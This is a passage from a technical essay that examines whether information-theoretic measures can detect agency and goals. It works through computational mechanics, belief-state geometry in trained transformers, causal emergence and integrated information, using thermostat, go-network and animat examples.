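Flint's test depends on how the system settles, which happens before the log becomes stationary, so requiring stationarity excludes much of what made the thermostat look like an agent. Once the six-state version has settled, its log never changes, so it has one causal state and 0 bits, just like a log of a stone. Someone could keep disturbing the room by occasionally opening a window, but much of the structure in the log would then come from that person's habits.

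### Policies as transducers

A policy responds to inputs, so its outputs alone don't describe it. Barnett and Crutchfield extend causal states to systems with inputs. A past now includes both inputs and outputs, and two pasts belong to the same causal state when, for every possible sequence of future inputs,

P(future outputs | future inputs, past 1) = P(future outputs | future inputs, past 2)

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them, given each input, make up the epsilon-transducer. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that it has the same three properties. Its states predict the outputs as well as the whole past does, no equally predictive set of states needs less memory, and any set that predicts as well with the same memory is the same set with different labels.

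For the heater, the result depends on how someone pairs the two columns of data. If each room temperature is paired with the heater position it causes, the heater's response depends only on the current input, so there is one causal state and C is 0 bits. If each temperature is paired with the heater's position at the same moment, the output depends on the previous temperature, which the transducer has to store. There are then two causal states, although the heater's wiring and behaviour are the same.

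With the delay, C also depends on the inputs. It equals the entropy of the room's temperature, so it is lower when the room is nearly always cold than when it is cold half the time. Barnett and Crutchfield remove this dependence by taking the highest value of C over all input processes, much as empowerment takes the maximum over all distributions of actions. For the heater with a delay, the highest value is 1 bit.

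Unlike the bare transition table, the transducer can distinguish the thermostat's heater from one on a timer that repeats off, on, on, off whatever the room's temperature. With the right starting position, the timer's heater produces the same record as the thermostat's. But its transducer has four causal states and 2 bits of memory, because it has to track its place in the sequence whatever the inputs are. To see the difference, an experimenter has to try inputs that don't occur in the original record. If the room is kept cold, only the timer's heater keeps switching. Barnett and Crutchfield make the related point that infinitely many transducers can turn one given process into another.

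Computational mechanics can distinguish a thermostat from a timer once someone specifies which variable is the input. But statistical complexity ranks them in the wrong order for a measure of agency. The thermostat, which responds to the room, has 0 bits, and the timer, which responds to nothing, has 2. Bennett's thermostat has one bit of memory and two causal states, which makes it more complex than the simple thermostat but hardly more goal-directed.

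The same problem is worse for the go network. Given the whole position, including any earlier moves that the rules make relevant, KataGo's frozen network returns the same move probabilities regardless of how the position arose. It therefore has one causal state and a statistical complexity of 0 bits, as does an untrained network with random weights.

If only the opponent's moves count as input, the system itself has to remember the board, and its statistical complexity rises quickly. If the opponent opens at a random point on the 19 × 19 board, the system already has to remember log₂ 361 ≈ 8.5 bits. But a player who chose legal moves at random would also have to remember which points were occupied. Statistical complexity therefore depends on how much of the past is stored inside the system's boundary, and it may be no higher for a strong player than for a weak one.

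A language model's complexity also depends on what counts as its input. If the input is the whole context, a frozen model has one causal state. If the input is only the newest piece of text, the model's state has to include the conversation so far, so its complexity is large whether or not it is pursuing a goal.

### Adding a utility function

Brodu shows how something like a goal can enter this framework. He starts with a user who watches a system and has to act on predictions about it. A utility function U(y, z) gives the user's benefit from acting on prediction y when the outcome is z.

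In his example, the user has to decide whether to set up equipment outdoors. It earns 1 in the sun and loses 2 in the rain. Keeping it indoors earns 0 if it rains, but a missed sunny day costs 1. If q is the probability of sun, the expected utilities are

outdoors: q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2

indoors: −q

so the equipment should go outdoors when q is above ½. If rain did 10 units of damage instead of 2, it should go outdoors only when q is above 5/6. A causal state of the weather with a 60% chance of sun would then call for the opposite decision, although nothing about the weather had changed.

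Brodu defines decisional states by merging all causal states that have the same best predictions and the same expected utility. For instance, if snow harms the equipment exactly as much as rain, two causal states with the same chance of sun but different chances of snow become one decisional state. Tracking the merged states never takes more memory than tracking the causal states, and often takes less.

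Suppose someone watching the four-state thermostat only wants to predict whether the room will be warm at the next step. The room's four causal states then merge into two decisional states, and the required memory falls from 2 bits to 1. But the current decisional state no longer determines the next one. Over a cycle, the decisional states are "cold next", "warm next", "warm next", "cold next", so either state can follow "warm next", depending on what came before it. Brodu warns that this can happen with decisional states in general.

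The causal states come from the process, but Brodu writes that the utility function "encodes external information not available in the original data". He compares it to a Bayesian prior. A constant utility function merges all the causal states into one decisional state with an entropy of 0 bits, which is another form of the zero-reward problem. Different utility functions can also produce the same grouping. For example, doubling all the payoffs changes none of the decisions.

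Brodu's utility function belongs to the observer, not the system. One could instead look inside a trained policy for distinctions it has dropped. If its memory separates sun from rain but never rain from snow, that is some evidence that only the first distinction matters to what it does. But this would at most rule out some goals, and a policy can also drop a distinction because it lacks the capacity to track it.

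### Belief states in trained networks

Several experiments have looked for the states of the best possible predictor inside networks trained by gradient descent only to predict the next symbol.

They use a close relative of causal states. Suppose the thermometer is wrong 10% of the time and someone starts a log without knowing which of the four positions the room is in, so each position has probability ¼ at first. After one cold reading, positions 0 and 1 have probability 0.45 each, and positions 2 and 3 have 0.05 each. The room then moves one step. If the next reading is also cold, the probability of position 1 rises to 0.81.

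This list of probabilities is a belief state. Since the probabilities add up to 1, two numbers specify a belief about three hidden states, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each possible history leads to a point, and for some processes the points form a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every scale.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests whether such a shape appears in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The researchers trained the network on sequences from Mess3, a known process with three hidden states, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would believe after every sequence. They then recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, at every position of every input sequence, and looked for a linear projection from the final activations to those beliefs.

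They found a two-dimensional slice of the activations in which the points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The match went along with better prediction, measured by a lower cross-entropy loss. The network had been trained only to predict the next symbol and had never been given the hidden states or the beliefs.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why prediction should lead to such a shape. The probability of any future can be written as a product,

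P(future | past) = η(past) · w(future)

where the vector η summarizes the past and w depends only on the future in question. If two pasts have nearby vectors η, their predictions must be similar. A network that keeps track of η has everything it needs for prediction, however long the past is.

A later experiment complicates the idea that there is one smallest model. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) uses processes that generate ordinary strings of symbols, but whose smallest known descriptions use the mathematics of quantum theory or go beyond it. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, learned the geometry of these descriptions. For a process called the Bloch Walk, the researchers compared the activations with the quantum geometry and with a classical approximation based on the last three symbols.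 During training, the activations moved closer to the quantum geometry.

Two architectures arrived at the same geometry, which suggests that the geometry comes from the process rather than from the network's design. This is some of the best evidence in this field that a trained system can contain a structure that a theorem predicts. But the researchers had built the processes themselves, so they knew what to look for.

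*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves closer to real language. A language model wrote ordinary text while the researchers steered some of its internal features according to a hidden Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Transformers trained on the text learned the belief geometry of the planted chain, but the expected ring no longer appeared in the two directions along which the activations varied most. The researchers leave a test on an existing language model to future work. This would require guessing a hidden variable in natural text (perhaps something to do with syntax), estimating how it changes, and predicting its shape inside the model.

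### The world through an interface

A policy also operates in an environment that responds to it. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) swaps the transducer's inputs and outputs, so that the agent's actions are the inputs and the outcomes it observes are the outputs. The practical motivation is testing AI agents in simulated worlds before release. A perfect simulation of a robot's surroundings could in principle include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet, but nearly all of that detail would not affect what the robot senses.

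The interface is the relation between an agent's actions and its outcomes, given by the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. An agent cannot distinguish two worlds with the same interface, however intelligent it is, just as a brain in a vat could not tell that a computer was producing its sensations.

One valid model of the interface uses the full history of actions and outcomes as its state. Rosas and colleagues reduce such models by merging states that behave alike, an operation called bisimulation. They consider predictive models, whose states carry no information about future outcomes beyond what the history already provides. They prove that every predictive model of an interface reduces to the same epsilon-transducer, which is therefore the smallest predictive model and a natural standard for what an agent can learn.

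The six-state thermostat illustrates this, with the heater as the agent and the room as its environment. If the sensor reports cold, comfortable or warm, the epsilon-transducer of the room has three states. If the sensor reports only whether the room is cold, the smallest model has two. In this system, a room that has warmed up never gets cold again, so whatever the heater does, the sensor's later reports are the same for a comfortable room as for a warm one, and those two states merge.

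The interface is still a choice, though often a well-motivated one. A robot's motors and cameras, for example, are physical parts. The choice is less clear for a language model agent, whose outcomes could be single pieces of text, complete replies from a tool, or changes to a file. Rosas and colleagues also allow the outcome to include a reward. The smallest model then has to predict the reward too, but only because someone chose to include it in the outcome.

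An epsilon-transducer is the smallest predictive model only among those whose states can be worked out from the past. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a transducer that can be generated with two hidden states and 1 bit of memory. An observer who sees only the inputs and outputs can't always tell which hidden state the system is in, and the epsilon-transducer needs infinitely many causal states, with about 2.71 bits of memory, to track what the observer can know. The two-state model is smaller, but its state contains information that nobody could get from past inputs and outputs.

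Rosas and colleagues go further and allow models with negative internal "probabilities", as long as the probabilities of actual outcomes are correct. These models can have the smallest possible number of states. But nobody can simulate a path through their hidden states, because an event can't happen with probability −0.2. The epsilon-transducer is therefore unique among models that an observer can build from the past, and someone may reasonably want a different kind. The experiments with quantum geometry suggest that trained networks don't always implement classical models either.

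### A model of the world is not a goal

The reversed thermostat shows how a world model differs from a goal. Swapping the wires changes when the heater turns on but leaves the room's response to heat unchanged, so the room has the same epsilon-transducer with either heater. Ignoring the delay, each heater's policy has one causal state and a statistical complexity of 0 bits. Neither the model of the environment nor the complexity of the policy is therefore enough to tell which heater warms a cold room.

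A system can have a complete world model without acting at all. In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) call a system that builds an epsilon-machine of its environment a "cognitive agent", but this agent only observes. It would fail at least one of the four conditions for agency described earlier, because it is not the source of any action. Similarly, the transformer trained on Mess3 tracks the hidden state of a process that it can't influence.

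Finding accurate beliefs in such a network after training doesn't show that it has the goal of predicting well. Low prediction error was the standard during training, but the frozen network may not do anything to keep its predictions accurate. The same question arose about KataGo and winning. To test for this goal, one would have to give the network actions that make its future inputs easier or harder to predict and see which it chooses.

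Pursuing a goal doesn't always require a full world model either. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that it is easy to invent tasks in which the best rule of behaviour doesn't use causal states. For example, if the goal is to keep the four-state room warm, a heater that is always on does it perfectly and needs no information about the room. Some theorems show that agents capable enough across many tasks must contain a world model, but they don't show that every system containing a world model is such an agent.

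A world model can still help identify a system's goal, because it shows which distinctions the system could act on. An experimenter can then change one of the system's beliefs and see whether its actions change. If changing an agent's internal estimate of a coin's location makes the agent change direction, the estimate affects its behaviour. Whether the agent moves toward the coin or away from it is separate evidence about its goal, and can't be read from the geometry of its beliefs.

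### The cost of finding the states

Reconstructing an epsilon-machine is practical for a system with few states and a long record. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect existing algorithms to find the true machine given unlimited time and data, but they say the theory of the errors made when time and data are limited is still incomplete. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) calls the lack of a general-purpose construction method the main drawback of epsilon-machines.

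The first obstacle is the number of pasts. Go has 362 possible moves, which gives about 6 × 10¹² different sequences of five moves, ignoring the rules. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten pieces, and a language model's context can be many thousands of times longer. Each past must also be compared with others over all possible futures. A frozen network is easier to study than a natural system because an experimenter can give it any input and read the exact output probabilities instead of estimating them, but the number of inputs to try remains the same.

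Algorithms that work with less data require more choices from the user. Besides the utility function, Brodu's method requires a way to estimate probabilities, a procedure for clustering them, and a threshold for treating two distributions as the same. He provides defaults for the main procedures, but the user can replace them.

The threshold matters especially for neural networks, whose outputs vary continuously. Two contexts that differ by a comma usually give slightly different probabilities, so under the exact definition nearly every context is its own causal state. Merging contexts whose predictions are close enough reduces the number of states, but the uniqueness theorem no longer applies, and the states can depend on which pair one merges first. Suppose three contexts give the next word a probability of 0.300, 0.308 and 0.316, and that differences below 0.01 don't count. The second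 context can be merged with either the first or the third, but the first and third are too far apart to merge with each other.

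## Effective information and the choice of scale

The theory of causal emergence uses a different rule for merging states. It describes a system at the scale where the system's present state has the strongest causal influence on its next one. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2013. They measured causal influence by effective information and proposed searching all coarse-grainings for the one with the highest value. If this works, the transition table determines the right scale, so no observer has to choose it.

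In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), Hoel also connects the theory to agency, calling causal emergence "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real" rather than a convenient approximation of what the atoms are doing.

### Setting every state equally often

To calculate effective information (EI), one sets a system to each of its N states equally often, lets it take one step, and works out the mutual information between the state one set and the state that followed. If T(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, then

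EI = (1/N) Σ T(i, j) log₂ [ N T(i, j) / Σₖ T(k, j) ]

where the first sum runs over all i and j. The formula contains nothing but the transition table. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, therefore call EI an intrinsic property of the system. Ordinary mutual information also depends on how often each state happens to occur.

Their simplest example has four states. If the system is in state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three states, each with probability ⅓. If it is in state 4, it stays there. When all four states are equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely one step later, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty if that state is 1, 2 or 3 and none if it is 4, which averages to 1.19 bits. EI is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

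We can group states 1 to 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B to B, so EI is 1 bit. The gain of 0.19 bits is the causal emergence. The system's later behavior doesn't depend on which of the three states in A it occupies, so the coarse description leaves out only noise.

EI splits into two parts and a factor for size:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ N

determinism = 1 − S(next | present) / log₂ N

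degeneracy = 1 − S(next) / log₂ N

Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the next state is completely random. Degeneracy is 0 if the successors are spread evenly over all the states and 1 if every state leads to the same state.

| Description of the chain | Bits | Determinism | Degeneracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four separate states | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
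| 1 and 2 lumped | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 1, 2 and 3 lumped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 lumped, with weights ¾ and ¼ | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Coarse-graining can raise or lower effective information (EI). Yuan and colleagues also describe a network of four yes-or-no variables with an EI of 1.15 bits. One way of grouping its states raises this to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18 bits.

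### Where the extra 0.19 bits come from

In the last row of the table, the coarse description keeps the weights of the detailed one. States 1 to 3 had a weight of ¼ each, so A gets ¾ and B gets ¼. The mutual information is then 0.81 bits, the same as for the detailed description, so the earlier gain came entirely from raising the weight of state 4 from ¼ to ½.

The main objection to causal emergence, which Aaronson makes in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, is that the coarse distribution should come from adding up the detailed one. The data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can never create information, assumes the same thing. Lumping states is a kind of processing, so under this assumption the coarse description can't have more mutual information between present and next state than the detailed one.

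The detailed description also reaches 1 bit if states 1 to 3 are weighted 1/6 each and state 4 is weighted 1/2. The uncertainty about the next state is then 1.79 bits, and knowing the present state reduces it to 0.79 bits. So the chain can transmit 1 bit from present to future at either scale, and the detailed description scores lower only because equal weights don't maximize the information transmitted.

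Equal weights also depend on how finely someone has divided the system. Suppose state 4 turns out to be three states, which also jump at random among themselves. The detailed description now has six states and an EI of log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit, the same as the coarse one, so there is no longer any causal emergence, although A and B behave exactly as before. Hoel (2025) presents a similar system in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, with eight states in two groups of four, and finds it counterintuitive that EI detects no emergence there.

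Hoel defends equal weights by arguing that anyone who tests a light switch compares "up" with "down", and doesn't weight the two positions by the number of atoms in each. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, compare the procedure to running a randomized controlled trial at every scale. I think the switch example is a good argument for weighting the two positions equally once somebody has decided to study the switch, but a weaker one for comparing scores between scales, because those scores come from two different experiments.

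### Which groupings are allowed

A search for the best coarse-graining also needs a rule about which ones to consider. Yuan and colleagues mention two candidates besides maximizing EI. Lumpability roughly requires that all states in a lump have the same probability of moving to any given other lump. Commutativity requires that grouping the states and then running the system gives the same result as running it and then grouping.

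The four-state chain satisfies both, but fails them after a small change. Suppose state 3 now leads to state 4 with probability 0.1 and to states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. The two-state description still has the highest EI, at 0.89 bits against 0.73 for the detailed one. But it gives the system in A a 3.3% chance of leaving at the next step, whereas the true chance is 10% from state 3 and zero from the other two. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that the original search maximizes EI without accounting for such errors.

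The thermostat with four states shows a worse failure. Its EI is 0 bits when its states are grouped by room temperature, and stays at 0 when we run this coarse table for two steps. But if we run the detailed table for two steps and then group the states, the room temperature alternates and EI is 1 bit. Coarse-graining over states and over time don't commute here, so an observer can't choose the scale first and the time step afterwards.

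In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel deals with this by testing every grouping. The test starts a random walker in each state, compares its movements at the two scales over five steps, and discards the grouping if they differ at all. Jansma and Hoel drop the test, saying that it made no significant difference to their results, though they don't show the data. It does change the result for the leaky chain, because it rejects the two-state description, which would otherwise rank first. It would do so even if the leak were one in a million.

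A tolerance for small errors seems more sensible than either rule, and Liu and Zhang define one, but someone has to set it. They conclude that picking the best coarse-graining makes emergence less dependent on the observer but doesn't remove the dependence. Which coarse-graining is best depends on the measure and the constraints, and several can tie.

### A dozen measures of causation

One reply to these objections is that causal emergence doesn't depend on EI in particular. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, examined over a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics. They show that these measures combine two basic quantities, or generalizations of them. For a cause c and an effect e,

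sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | any cause except c)

Determinism generalizes sufficiency, and low degeneracy generalizes necessity. The philosopher Ellery Eells measured causal strength by how much a cause c raises the probability of an effect e, which equals sufficiency + necessity − 1.

In the original chain, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability ⅓, so the sufficiency of state 1 for state 2 is ⅓. If the system starts in one of the other three states, all equally likely, the probability of state 2 is (⅓ + ⅓ + 0)/3 = 2/9, so the necessity is 1 − 2/9 = 7/9. Eells's measure gives ⅓ + 7/9 − 1 = 1/9. The psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure divides this by the necessity, which gives 1/7. For A as the cause of A, both measures give 1, because A always leads to A and nothing else does.

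Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence with every measure they tried. The journal version, *Consilience in Causation*, reports that effective information is the most conservative of these measures.

This does show that the effect doesn't depend on one formula. But the dozen measures are built from the same two components, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If one component tends to be higher for coarse descriptions, most of the measures will be too. Sufficiency does tend to be higher, since it is easier to guarantee "one of states 1 to 3" than to guarantee state 2. Necessity tends to be lower, because a broader effect usually has more possible causes, but the two tendencies don't necessarily cancel out.

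The choice of distribution also remains. Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that necessity is undefined until someone specifies how likely each of the other causes is. In the chain, the value of 2/9 depends on giving states 2, 3 and 4 equal weight.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel has since replaced the first version of the theory with a new one, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal as *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026). The new version drops the factor log₂ N and scores each scale by determinism minus degeneracy (the last column of the table above) or by sufficiency + necessity − 1. It also no longer assumes that there is a single right scale. It starts from the detailed description, merges states step by step, and credits each scale with what it adds to the score.

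In the four-state chain, the detailed description contributes 0.41, lumping states 1 and 2 adds 0.17, and lumping state 3 with them adds another 0.42, for a total of 1. Hoel calls the entropy of the gains "emergent complexity". For gains of 0.17 and 0.42, it is 0.87 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two steps.

Hoel's version follows one path from fine to coarse, so someone has to choose the path. He proposes the longest path to the highest-scoring grouping, but the chain has three such paths, depending on which two states merge first. Jansma and Hoel remove this choice by comparing every grouping with the best of all the finer ones that lead to it. There are many groupings to compare, 4,140 for a system of only eight states, but few contribute anything. In the chain, five of the 15 do: the detailed description, the three that merge two of the random states, and the one that merges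 all three.

Jansma and Hoel also tried a system of five states, consisting of a source, a cycle of two states and two sinks. Five of its 52 groupings contributed, and the largest contribution came from lumping the states into source, cycle and sink. This is encouraging, because most people would group the states that way by eye, and the method found that grouping from the transition table alone. But a different rule for dividing the credit could give different contributions. Jansma and Hoel note that their contributions don't generally add up to the total, and mention other rules that might produce ones that do.

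### Does the new version remove the choice?

Hoel still recommends equal weights at every scale but says that causal emergence no longer requires them. This mostly holds for the chain. If the two-state description keeps the weights ¾ and ¼, it scores 0.81, still higher than the detailed description's 0.41. With sufficiency and necessity, the two-state description scores 1 for any nonzero weights, and the detailed one always scores less.

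But when the weights stay the same, any gain in determinism minus degeneracy comes from dividing by a smaller number. This score is the mutual information divided by log₂ N. Both descriptions of the chain carry 0.81 bits, which the detailed score divides by 2 and the coarse score divides by 1. By the data processing inequality, coarse-graining cannot increase the number of bits under these conditions. The coarse description therefore conveys no more about the future than the detailed one, though what it conveys is a larger share of the maximum possible for its number of states.

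That share may well be worth measuring, but detail in itself does not raise it, so the two versions of the theory can lead to different choices of scale for the same system. Jansma and Hoel build systems out of separate cycles in which the state moves on with probability 0.8 and stays the same with probability 0.2. Together, two such four-state cycles have an EI of 2.28 bits. Lumping each cycle into a single state leaves 1 bit, so the detailed description scores higher under the first version. The new score is 0.76 for the detailed description and 1 for the lumped one, which reverses the ranking.

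Hoel says that anyone who wants a single, fairly detailed scale can put the size factor back in. That is reasonable for a modeller, but the scale then depends on how much the modeller values detail. The new version answers the narrow objection because whether there is a gain rarely depends on equal weights, although the size of the gain still does. Jansma and Hoel also assume that the system has a well-defined finest scale with known transition probabilities. For a brain or a neural network, an observer would have to supply both.

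### Agents at the right scale

None of these scores separates agents from other systems. In the thermostat's cycle, every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so determinism is 1, degeneracy is 0 and EI is 2 bits. The clock and the thermostat with its wires reversed score the same. All three have the highest possible score at the detailed level, so none shows causal emergence in either version. The four-state chain does show causal emergence, but it has no goal and only moves randomly among three states or stays in the fourth.

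Degeneracy also conflicts more specifically with goal-directedness. The six-state thermostat, which settles from any starting point, has an EI of 1.92 bits out of a possible 2.58. All of the loss is degeneracy, because some states share a successor. A controller that reached its target from any state in one step would have an EI of 0. In Flint's test, this convergence on a target is the mark of an optimizing system, but it lowers EI.

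Causal emergence could offer a scale at which to look for an agent. Hoel illustrates this with a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The room's temperature is necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of the air molecules isn't, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading. This is a reason to describe the room by its temperature, and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about whether thermostats are agents. A defence of some frames of reference over others needs reasons of this kind.

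The six-state thermostat is a small example of what such a search might find. "Comfortable, on" and "warm, on" both lead to "warm, off". While the heater is on, the difference between comfortable and warm doesn't affect what comes next, so a description of the control loop can leave it out. Merging the two states raises EI only from 1.918 to 1.922 bits, but it raises determinism minus degeneracy from 0.74 to 0.83.

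But the search can also discard the control loop. A heating system could have a winter programme and a summer programme, with nothing that ever switches between them. Each programme is a four-step cycle of room and heater states that sometimes stays on the same step, so the system has the same structure as the earlier one with two separate cycles. Under the new version, the highest-scoring description specifies only which programme is running and omits the room and the heater. Someone looking for an agent only at that scale would find two states that never change. Anyone using the method to look for agents should therefore examine every scale that contributes, including the most detailed one.

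### Estimating it in neural networks

Yuan and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the EI of a trained network, which doesn't have a short table of states. The older one divides the range of every input and output into bins and treats each bin as a state. This takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, and the result depends on the bins. For example, a network that copies one number has an EI of 3 bits with eight bins and 4 bits with sixteen.

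The other method treats the network as a smooth function f plus random noise of standard deviation σ. For one input x, set with equal probability anywhere in a range of length L, and one output,

EI ≈ ln [ L / (σ√(2πe)) ] + average of ln |f′(x)|

in nats. Steep functions score higher because they spread neighbouring inputs further apart relative to the noise. But L matters as well. If f is a straight line, doubling the range adds 1 bit, and for a comparable network with a thousand inputs and outputs it adds a thousand bits. The researchers who developed this method found that EI grew with the number of dimensions, so that the detailed description often won for no good reason. They then divided EI by the number of dimensions, after which L cancels out of the comparison between scales. Like the division by log₂ N, this changes which descriptions win.

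Anyone applying the formula must also choose the noise level, σ. A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so its own σ is zero and the formula gives infinity. The researchers set σ from the network's prediction error on its training data. That makes sense for a network that models some other system, such as a flock or a brain. For a policy, the measured strength of causation inside the network would then depend on how well the network matches something outside it.

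Equal weights cause more trouble here than in a chain of four states. To apply them to KataGo, one would make each of the board's 361 points black, white or empty at random, and almost none of the resulting positions would resemble a real game position. A random sequence from a language model's vocabulary is nearly always gibberish. EI would then mostly describe how the network handles inputs it never receives. One could use real games or real text instead, but the result would be ordinary mutual information, which changes with the data.

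Finding the best scale is also hard. One program, the Neural Information Squeezer, trains a network to find a coarse-graining and the coarse dynamics together, and a later version maximizes EI directly. Liu and Zhang report that newer work also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a given accuracy. This requirement rules out some of the distortions described above.

A shortcut avoids the search, though it still requires the full transition table. It uses the table's singular values, which measure how strongly the table preserves differences between distributions over the states. In the four-state chain, these values are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Hoel's version of the shortcut drops the first value, which carries no information about causation, and subtracts the average of the remaining three from the largest of them. The result, 1 − ⅓ = ⅔, equals the gain in sufficiency and necessity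 from lumping states 1 to 3.

Hoel suggests that the new version could help with AI interpretability and safety, and notes that EI changes as networks learn. But the systems in *Causal Emergence 2.0* are small Markov chains, and the largest networks that Jansma and Hoel analyse have 40 states. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, lists among the open problems for such measures large systems and non-Markovian ones, in which the present state isn't enough to predict the next. A language model agent is non-Markovian if its state is defined as only the latest message. If its state is defined as the whole context, the agent never returns to the same state while the context keeps growing, so nobody can estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows another. *Reconciling emergences* instead defines causal emergence by synergy, the information that parts carry only jointly,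 and offers criteria that are practical to calculate in large systems.

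## Integration and synergy in trained agents

Hoel's version of causal emergence involves merging a system's states to look for a whole. Another approach leaves the parts as they are and measures how much of the future depends on them jointly. On this view, an agent's parts together determine what happens next, whereas in a heap of unconnected parts, each part's own state predicts its future as well as anything can.

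### Integrated information

Integrated information, written Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness, but researchers also apply it to much simpler systems. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, discuss a basic version for a system with two parts:

Φ = I(X; X′) − I(X₁; X₁′) − I(X₂; X₂′)

Here X is the state of the whole, X₁ and X₂ are the states of the parts, and a prime marks the next step. In the four-state thermostat, room and heater together determine the next state, which gives 2 bits of information. Neither predicts its own next state, so Φ is 2 bits. If an observer describes the same cycle by room and "right", Φ drops to 1 bit because "right" predicts its own next value. If the observer records only every second step, room and heater each predict their own next recorded state perfectly,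 and Φ is 0.

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) uses a more demanding version. The calculation puts the system in every state equally often, as effective information does, and measures how much each mechanism's present state narrows down the system's past and next states. Φ is roughly the information lost when the system is divided in the way that loses the least. A set of elements forms a unit with its own border if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set. If signals run only one way, at least one part is not influenced by the rest, and Φ is 0. The thermostat's room and heater pass because they influence each other, but the room and "right" fail because "right" flips whatever the room does.

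### Controllers that evolved to catch blocks

Albantakis applied this to animats, simulated creatures whose small networks evolve instead of learning. Each animat lived in a 16-by-36 grid where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. It had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain could have two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each on or off, and began with no connections. Fifty separate populations went through 60,000 generations of mutation and selection for handling blocks correctly.

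Thirteen populations produced animats that never made a mistake. An observer could describe everything these animats did as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but only six of the thirteen had feedback connections. In a brain without feedback, Φ is 0, and any border around a group of elements would be arbitrary. Even in a brain with feedback, the integrated unit is smaller than the whole network, because the sensors receive nothing from the other elements and the motors send nothing back. In one of Albantakis's examples, the unit consists of two hidden elements.

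Albantakis concludes that the reason the animats seem to act with intention "lies within ourselves, not within the animats". Feedback doesn't give them goals of their own either, in Albantakis's view, because that would take far more mechanisms. Albantakis leaves open what kind of structure would be enough. In a harder version of the task that needed more memory, evolution favoured more integrated brains, though in principle a large enough network without feedback could solve any task.

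The experiment shows that an animat can perform flawlessly without being integrated. Concluding that such an animat has no goals requires the theory's premise that only an integrated unit can have anything that matters to it. Dennett counts a goal as real if it helps predict behaviour, and by that standard all thirteen animats would have the same goal. Albantakis also measures only the loops inside the brain. Another loop runs through the world, because an animat's movement changes what its sensors detect, which changes its next move. The thermostat's heater depends on the same kind of loop, since it has no feedback of its own and forms a unit only together with the room.

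By this standard, the go network has a Φ of 0 however well it plays, because its signals run only from the board to the move. A language model's signals also run one way while it produces each token. Its output feeds back into it only through the text it has already written, so its Φ can be above 0 only if that text is counted as part of the system.

### Synergy

Systems with the same value of Φ, a measure of integration, can differ greatly. Mediano and colleagues describe three systems of two coins, each with a Φ of 1 bit. In the first, the second coin copies the first coin's previous state, and the first coin is random. In the second, one coin shows whether the two previously matched, and the other is random. In the third, both coins land at random, except that whether they match never changes. The first system only moves information from one part to another. In the third, neither coin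 alone predicts anything about either coin's future, but whether they will match is perfectly predictable from whether they match now.

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, separates synergy, the information that parts carry only jointly, from the other ways in which two sources X₁ and X₂ can inform someone about a target Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

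I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

Redundancy is what either source would reveal, and unique information is what only one of them would.

In *Reconciling emergences*, Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues use this to define causal emergence without a coarse-graining. A feature of the system is emergent if it predicts something about the future that no single part predicts. They prove that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts carry synergy about its next state, so one can test for emergence without first proposing a feature. They split this synergy into downward causation, which is what the whole predicts about individual parts, as in the second pair of coins, and causal decoupling, which is what it predicts only about the whole, as in the third.

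Synergy is hard to calculate in large systems, so the paper adds a shortcut for a feature V that someone has already picked:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; V′)

V is emergent if Ψ is positive, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive because the calculation subtracts information shared by several parts more than once. In the Game of Life, researchers set small moving patterns on a collision course, and V recorded which kinds were on the board. Ψ was 0.58, so the kinds of pattern predicted the outcome better than the 225 cells did when their separate contributions were added up. In a simulated flock of ten birds, Ψ for the flock's centre was positive only when the birds avoided one another moderately, so the test was inconclusive in the other cases.

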